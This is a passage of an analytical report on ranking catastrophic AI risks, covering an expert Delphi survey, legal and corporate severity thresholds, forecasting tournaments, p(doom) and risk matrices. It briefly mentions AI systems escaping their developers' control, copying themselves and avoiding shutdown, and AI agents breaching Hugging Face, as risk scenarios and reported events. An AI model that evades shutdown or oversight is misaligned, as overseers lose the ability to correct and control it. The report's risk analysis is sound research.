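Some anchors are too severe for their level. Permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world is on level 5, alongside a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

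#### Very wide levels

Level 5 runs from a million deaths to human extinction, or more than 8 billion deaths, a factor of about 8,000. Level 4 is wider in relative terms, running from 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000.

The three invented risks from the first section show how much detail these levels lose. Five of their six outcomes are on level 4, though they range from 2,000 deaths in the milder grid attack to 1 million from the milder virus. The worst virus is on level 5, the same grade as extinction.

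A scale on which each level is ten times as bad as the one before would need about ten levels to get from one death to extinction. It would put all six outcomes on separate levels, except that the worst hospital failure (100,000 deaths) and the worst grid attack (500,000) would share one. But experts would have to spread their estimates for each risk over twice as many levels.

Wide severity levels also make results hard to compare across studies. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. Forecasters who give a much lower probability for the stricter outcome may not disagree with the Delphi experts.

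#### What to add up, and what to compare it with

One expert in the study wrote that it would be hard to keep losses from discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year. An annual loss of $20 billion falls between levels 4 and 5, but over the study's five years it adds up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on the scale. The anchors don't specify whether to grade the worst single event, the worst year or the five-year total, and for slow, widespread harms this choice can determine the level.

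Another expert asked whether the rubric measured all harm involving an AI system or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Versions of it overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die. If the alternative is an accurate blood test, the formula caused those deaths. But if the alternative is a test that the same patients couldn't afford, abandoning the formula might save few of them. The expert also asked how to count companies' gains from an AI system's errors, which might cancel out other companies' losses.

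### The case for a single rubric

Saeri and colleagues tested the survey on six experts from research, policy and industry, who thought aloud as they completed it. The test version set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. The testers thought this was too low compared with the other anchors, and some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, which also matched other work on global catastrophic risks. The change was an improvement, because the old threshold implied a value of only $10,000 per death.

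It also left a gap, because level 4 still ends at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that another level would have made the survey more demanding without making it much more precise. But extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

Their defence of the rubric as a whole is stronger. A ranking of 24 very different risks needs a common scale, and any common scale has to equate unlike things. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and don't claim to know. They used the best rubric they could find, and think a better one would take a separate Delphi study on the anchors. Ten separate scales would have avoided the problem, but would have left readers to combine ten rankings themselves.

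A smaller change, asking each expert to mark the column that mattered most to their rating, would have let readers separate the risks that might kill a million people from those that might cost $100 billion. The authors suspect that some experts focused on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to count. The distinction matters because, according to the authors, small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% line they use to report the chance of catastrophe.

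### Severity lines in law and company policy

Lawmakers and companies usually need only one severity threshold, above which special duties apply. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The definition, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

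New York's RAISE Act will use the same figures. The state amended the law in March 2026 to align it with California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended threshold is more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in a single incident, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

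OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. In the April 2025 version, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it also guards against lesser harms but set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get enough attention. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

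The table lists these lines alongside others from this section. The last column shows the damage divided by the number of people at the point where each line starts.

| Line | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | 1 death | No figure | – |
| California and amended New York law, "catastrophic risk" | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
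| Original New York bill, "critical harm" | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Delphi rubric, "severe" | About 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Delphi rubric, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, "global catastrophe" | Over 1 billion deaths | No figure | – |

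OpenAI's figure is approximate because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are vague. Taking them as 2,000 people and $200 billion gives a rate of $100 million per person, about a thousand times the rate at the top of the Delphi rubric. The financial thresholds are similar, but OpenAI's threshold for deaths is hundreds of times lower. For example, a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would be catastrophic in the Delphi study and close to OpenAI's threshold. A designed virus that kills 20,000 people would be well over OpenAI's threshold but far from catastrophic in the Delphi study.

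The figures in these documents determine which harms count, though none of the documents presents them as an exchange rate between lives and money, and legislators may have just preferred round numbers. The American laws and OpenAI count serious injuries together with deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody can meet California's threshold.

A low threshold makes sense for a law that requires companies to plan and report, because those duties should begin well before a million people are at risk. But it would be nearly useless for ranking catastrophes, because everything from 51 deaths to extinction would fall in the same category.

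The American laws also count only harms caused in certain ways. California's definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. The faulty hospital software in the invented example would probably not qualify, even if it killed 100,000 people. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes other large harms. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold. Ranking severity by the law's definition would therefore miss the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes, as well as many ordinary accidents.

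### Tiers of uses and thresholds of capability

The AI Act's four tiers sort uses of AI by how the law treats them, from prohibited to largely unregulated. That order resembles a severity scale, but it doesn't measure how much harm each use would do. The high-risk tier includes both software that screens job applicants, where a failure can unfairly deny people jobs, and software that keeps an electricity grid safe, where a failure can kill people. Social scoring, where authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and then treat them worse in unrelated matters, is prohibited because it violates people's rights, whether or not anyone dies. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military purposes, so an autonomous weapon has no tier.

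The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", defined as a significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that measures computation rather than harm. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They set their own tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do.

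OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, includes foreseeable risks of severe harm in its definition of systemic risk, but day to day OpenAI classifies models by their capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold describes what the model can do, while the resulting damage depends on who can use it, how well the safeguards work and how quickly others fix the flaws.

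Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known types of weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. Novelty is a reasonable but rough guide to severity. Existing vaccines and treatments might not work against a new virus, but smallpox, a known virus, killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century.

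Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, in part because testers can check what a model can do more easily than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause. But a more capable model can have a lower expected harm. Suppose one model could carry out a $100 billion cyberattack, but only vetted security teams can use it, so the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. Its expected damage is $10 million a year. A model in a lower capability class could carry out only a $1 billion attack, but anyone can download it and the chance of an attack is 20% a year, so its expected damage is $200 million a year, twenty times as much.

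## Estimating how likely each level of harm is

Ranking risks by likelihood as well as severity requires a probability for each level of harm. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past AI catastrophes, so researchers ask people to judge how likely either a whole outcome or the steps leading to it are. The estimates vary enormously. Experts in the Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance that one category of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, while experts in an earlier forecasting tournament gave a 0.35% chance that AI of any kind would. The two groups used different definitions of catastrophe, which may explain most of the gap.

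### How the Delphi study collected its probabilities

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of those who gave the information, 45% worked at universities, 4% worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, and 79% came from North America or Europe.

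Each expert chose the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 35 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. This answer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15%. It also gives an average severity:

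(0.05 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.25

Asking experts how likely each level of harm is reveals more than asking them for a single grade. Two experts might both call a risk "substantial" while one thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance and the other 20%.

The published chance of catastrophe for each risk is the average of the points that experts gave to the top level of harm. For dangerous capabilities the average is 21.5%, which is possible even if every expert thought a catastrophe unlikely. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website for exploring the results, instead describes the published figure as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic". Readers could therefore think that about a fifth of the experts expected a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

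In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the previous round's answers, along with anonymous comments. The survey filled in their earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged them to keep those answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

They answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

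### The order under business as usual

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The table lists the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
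| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

This top five differs from the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. Experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing one and governance failure about 14%, both higher than false information. False information is in the top five because experts thought it quite likely to cause harm at the levels just below catastrophe.

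The 95% intervals show how much each average might change with a different set of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the actual answers and measuring how much the average varies. All five intervals include the range from 17% to 18%, so each risk, taken separately, is compatible with a chance of catastrophe in that range.

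Two risks can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, so a better test looks at the difference between them. If the groups of experts are treated as independent, dangerous capabilities are 8.7 percentage points above false information, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Weapons and cyberattacks are 8.2 points above false information, with a margin of about 7.7. In the other eight pairs, the margin is larger than the difference. There is roughly a 45% chance that a much larger panel would rank weapons and cyberattacks above dangerous capabilities, reversing the current order. Some experts rated both risks in a pair, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

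The study therefore gives fair evidence that the top two risks should rank above false information, but almost none about which of the two should rank first.

The intervals also leave out two sources of error. The experts could be wrong as a group, and each risk had a different group of raters, numbering from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If specialists in one field are gloomier than those in another, that difference affects the ranking even if the risks are equal. One way to check for this would be to have the same people rate all 24 risks.

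### How mitigations change the order

In the scenario with mitigations, average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Only five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, though no risk fell below 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
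| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. Competitive dynamics tied for first on average severity under business as usual, but with mitigations it had a lower chance of catastrophe than environmental harm, which was outside the original top five.

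Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why the biggest risks fell by the most percentage points. These risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have had further to fall. The last column offers some support for the third reason, because four of the five risks fell by similar proportions. Competitive dynamics fell by a larger proportion, which may mean that experts thought a race between developers was easier to restrain.

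These reductions don't measure the benefit of any particular policy. The survey described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few technical standards.

The two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 21.5% and 12%, each assume a different scenario. Someone who thinks the scenarios equally likely should put the chance at about 17%, the average of the two. Anyone who quotes 21.5% as a prediction is assuming that nobody adds new safeguards before 2030.

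### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

The five risks in the first table add up to 89.9%. Another 13 have at least 10% each and the remaining six at least 5% each, so the total for all 24 is at least about 250%. This means that about two and a half categories are expected to reach the catastrophic level. The total isn't the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which can't exceed 100%.

The chance that at least one category does so depends on how often the catastrophes coincide. If they always happened together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

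0.785 × 0.790 × 0.834 × 0.820 × 0.872 × 0.90¹³ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.07

That would leave about a 93% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for this joint probability. They could have obtained it with one more question about the chance of a catastrophe from any AI risk.

### Disagreement about the extremes

The experts' median ratings clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with little or no record to learn from (misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare) than about risks such as cybercrime.

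In their comments on misalignment, the experts disagreed widely. Some doubted that AI systems could have goals of their own. Another predicted that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. A clearer severity scale wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, which was about what AI will be able to do.

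An average can hide this kind of split. If nine experts give a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and a tenth gives it 90%, the mean is 10.8%, above the 10% line, even though nine of them are far below it. The median is 2%. The Delphi study reports means for the chance of catastrophe, while forecasting studies often report medians, so their results can differ even when people give the same answers.

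### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to Hadshar, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to share their best arguments as well as to predict accurately.

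The experts were much more worried about AI. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | About 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

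By 2025, researchers could check 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

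This counts against the superforecasters' very low figures if those figures depended on slow AI progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions overall, and the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster who was wrong about mathematics benchmarks could still be right about how hard it is to kill 800 million people.

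Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule would do well every year until the first catastrophe, so its accuracy is little evidence of how likely one is.

### Eight weeks of debate

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Because the organisers wanted people who disagreed, the results don't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

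Participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

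Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

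Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original estimate:

(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR (an independent AI evaluator) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

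The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or human well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, whereas their original estimates for 2100 had differed by a factor of 250. Many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI, but most of them expected it after 2100.

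*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also concludes that people disagree more about forecasts, causes and the meaning of intelligence and control than about moral values. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Participants who were concerned about AI pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

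### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Instead of judging a catastrophe all at once, a forecaster can break it into steps and estimate each one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes up the modelling of such pathways. If a catastrophe requires events A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A recent panel provides a short example with real numbers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event did occur, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031.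 Multiplying the two gives the chance of an event by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures, 70% and 25%, gives about 18%. This example has only two steps and is about timing, but the same multiplication applies to longer models.

Multiplying the median probabilities of two steps can give a misleading estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose three forecasters give the steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two probabilities gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The 16% above therefore only approximates what the median expert would have said if asked directly.

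Small differences in the probability assigned to each step also compound over a long chain. Five steps at 50% each give a 3% chance of catastrophe, while five at 70% give 17%, more than five times as high. This may be one reason the sceptics distrusted long arguments.

The steps must also be conditional. For example, suppose AI has a 10% chance of becoming able to disable power grids, and grid defences would fail against 10% of today's attacks. Multiplying these gives 1%. But an AI that capable would also be better at getting past defences. If they would fail half the time against it, the answer is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

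A chain also covers only one route to a catastrophe. For a full model, the forecaster has to think of the other routes and include them without counting the same catastrophe twice. Breaking a risk into steps makes it easier to find where two people disagree, but it doesn't supply evidence for the steps.

### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

One obvious difference is the threshold for a catastrophe, which is a million deaths in the Delphi study and about 800 million in the tournament. The Delphi figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 61 times the tournament experts' 0.35% for AI as a whole. An 800-fold increase in deaths is almost three tenfold increases, so the thresholds alone would explain the gap if each tenfold increase made a catastrophe about four times less likely. To explain the superforecasters' 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make it about 14 times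 less likely.

The 2026 panel gives better evidence because the same people answered for two thresholds. Their answers implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030, their median was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The probability was therefore roughly 16 to 190 times lower for the larger threshold, so a 61-fold gap would not be surprising even if both groups held the same views.

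Four years of AI progress don't seem to have changed experts' views of this outcome much. The 2022 tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and its experts' estimate of 0.35% falls between the 0.08% and 1% that the 2026 panel gave.

Different definitions can't explain everything, however. The 2026 panel's 16% covers AI events of every kind and counts any that kills 50 people. It should be well above the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, yet it is lower. There are several possible reasons:

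- A Delphi catastrophe could be something other than a deadly or costly event, such as a permanent surveillance state.
- The Delphi experts had to assume that there would be no new safeguards.
- The Delphi study reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise.
- The Delphi experts were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

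Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be more concerned and less well calibrated than skilled forecasters. The choice of respondents may matter a great deal, since the experts' estimate for 2030 in the tournament was 35 times the superforecasters'. But in the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave the smaller kind of harm a 70% chance by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The groups seem to disagree most about extreme outcomes.

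A bias that affected every risk equally would leave the Delphi order unchanged. If every figure were ten times too high, dangerous capabilities would still be first, at about 2%. A bias that differed between risks could change the order. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is too loose to confirm the order, because first and fifth place in their table differ by a factor of only 1.7.

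The threshold can also affect which danger ranks first. For events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, the 2026 panel most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon was in a lower group, with transport accidents. The Delphi study set a much higher threshold for deaths, and in it weapons and cyberattacks together ranked nearly first. The categories don't match exactly, but it makes sense that accidents would cause more of the smaller disasters and weapons more of the largest.

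The panel finished before AI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so its answers don't reflect that incident. No comparable panel seems to have published forecasts made since then.

### What "p(doom)" leaves undefined

People often sum up their fears about AI in one number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term doesn't specify an outcome, a deadline or conditions, and each can change the estimate a lot. The table gives the median forecasts of experts on the 2026 panel.

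| Outcome | Deadline | AI progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Not specified | 62% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Rapid | 10% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2050 | Rapid | 5% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Slow | 2% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2050 | Slow | 1% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2030 | Rapid | 1% |
| Over 10% of people die | 2030 | Slow | 0.08% |

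Even when the outcome is fixed at more than 10% of people dying, the highest forecast is 125 times the lowest. A forecast depends partly on what the forecaster assumes governments will do. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. One person may allow for such measures in their p(doom), while another assumes that nobody acts.

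"Doom" is also vague about how bad the outcome must be. In a comment on the debate between sceptics and concerned experts, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put human extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with the same view could give a p(doom) of 25% or 5%, depending on whether they counted all extremely bad outcomes or only extinction. The debate's definition leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny if the population and economy remain large, although Bostrom counts such a tyranny as existential.

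Lohn argues that a single probability has a deeper problem, because it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. He suggests three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert's probability of 25% could correspond to 0.25, 0.75 and 0, meaning that the expert knows the odds. It could also correspond to 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, meaning that the expert has almost no evidence, but the little there is counts three to one against a catastrophe.

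Lohn calls the first number "belief". "Plausibility" is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, or 1 minus the second number. Both are 25% for the first expert. For the second, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. An analyst can also adjust the numbers if they consider an expert unreliable. For an expert who gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0 and is judged 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3, which gives 0.06 and 0.24, and assigns the remaining 0.70 to the third.

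Lohn is right that policymakers should know whether an estimate reflects evidence or ignorance. His method is less helpful for ranking, because a risk whose probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.7% overlaps with almost every other risk. The ignorance figure may be the most useful part for ranking, because it would show where research is most likely to change the order.

### Risk that AI adds and risk that merely involves AI

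In June 2026, Vasco Grilo commented on Peter Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the Delphi results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might be associated with the risks only because people now use it in practically everything, and not because it had increased them.

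The risk that AI adds is the probability of a catastrophe with AI minus the probability without it. The risk associated with AI is the probability of a catastrophe in which AI plays some part. If criminals switch to AI tools but do no more damage than before, the associated risk rises and the added risk is zero. Added risk can be negative if AI prevents more harm than it causes. The Delphi experts estimated only the risks from AI, so their answers can't be used to separate added risk from associated risk.

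The 2026 panel comes closer to answering Grilo. Its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause if AI progress is rapid. With slow progress, the median estimate for AI was 2%. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress, so the total with slow progress would be about 7% (0.02 ÷ 0.30). Moving from slow to rapid progress therefore raises both the chance from AI and the total by about 8 percentage points. The total would not have risen if AI had only become associated with catastrophes that would have happened anyway. The calculation is rough because it combines medians, and it compares rapid progress with slow progress rather than with no AI.

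For less extreme harms, the distinction can determine whether a risk counts as catastrophic. The panel also forecast the annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. With slow AI progress, the median expert expected them to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the figures were $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Assuming steady growth between those years, losses from 2026 to 2030 would total about $170 billion with slow progress and $240 billion with rapid progress.

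Suppose AI progress is rapid and criminals use AI in nearly all of these crimes. An expert who counts all losses involving AI over the five years gets close to $240 billion, far above the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. An expert who counts only the losses added by rapid progress gets about $70 billion, which is below the threshold.

Cybercrime, inequality and false information existed long before AI. If some of the experts counted all the harm that involves AI, rather than only the harm AI adds, the Delphi ranking places these problems too high as dangers that AI creates. This distinction matters less for misalignment. Nearly all of that risk is added, because AI systems can't pursue the wrong goals if they don't exist.

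## Combining likelihood and severity into one order

Two people who agree on how likely and how severe every risk is can still rank the risks differently if they use different rules to combine likelihood with severity. If they have numerical estimates, they can multiply the two to get expected harm. Governments and companies often use grids or scores instead, which work with less precise estimates but can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

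### What a risk matrix can compare

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. An analyst places each risk in a cell, and the cell's label, such as low, medium or high, sets the risk's priority. Organisations use matrices to rank risks in areas such as terrorism, road building and climate change. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

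Cox examined the mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks. A cell for probabilities from 1% to 10% and tolls from 100 to 10,000 deaths can hold risks with anywhere from 1 to 1,000 expected deaths, all given the same priority. The cells also overlap in expected harm. The next cell up in likelihood, from 10% to 100%, can hold risks with 10 to 10,000 expected deaths, so a risk there may have fewer expected deaths than one in the cell below.

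A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's that uses a grid from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. The grid rates the first leak a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible, and the second a high risk because ten pounds counts as marginal or critical. But the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

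According to Cox, such reversals can be common enough to make a matrix worse than random guessing when the more severe risks are also less likely. A two-by-two grid shows how. Its axes are probability and harm, each running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both axes is rated low, and a risk above 0.5 on only one is rated medium. In the table, each risk's probability and harm add up to 0.75.

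| Probability | Harm | Label | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Both risks rated low have a higher expected harm than any of the three rated medium, so ordering them at random would work better. Real matrices have more cells and usually do better than this. But AI risks tend to follow the same pattern as this example, since scams are common and fairly mild while the worst catastrophes are improbable.

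Cox adds that nobody can rate an uncertain outcome objectively, so two analysts can give opposite ratings to the same risks. For example, one may rate a cyberattack by its most likely result and the other by its worst.

### The UK National Risk Register

One of the best-known public matrices is in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment of dangers to the country. The register covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks.

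For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after discounting highly unlikely variations. They estimate how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do, then plot the two estimates as one point. The Register therefore doesn't estimate expected harm, which would also include milder and more extreme versions of the event. A reasonable worst case helps officials decide how many stretchers or generators to keep, but "reasonable" has no numerical definition.

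The table gives the bands from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023). Each row shows what one score means on the two scales.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
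| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

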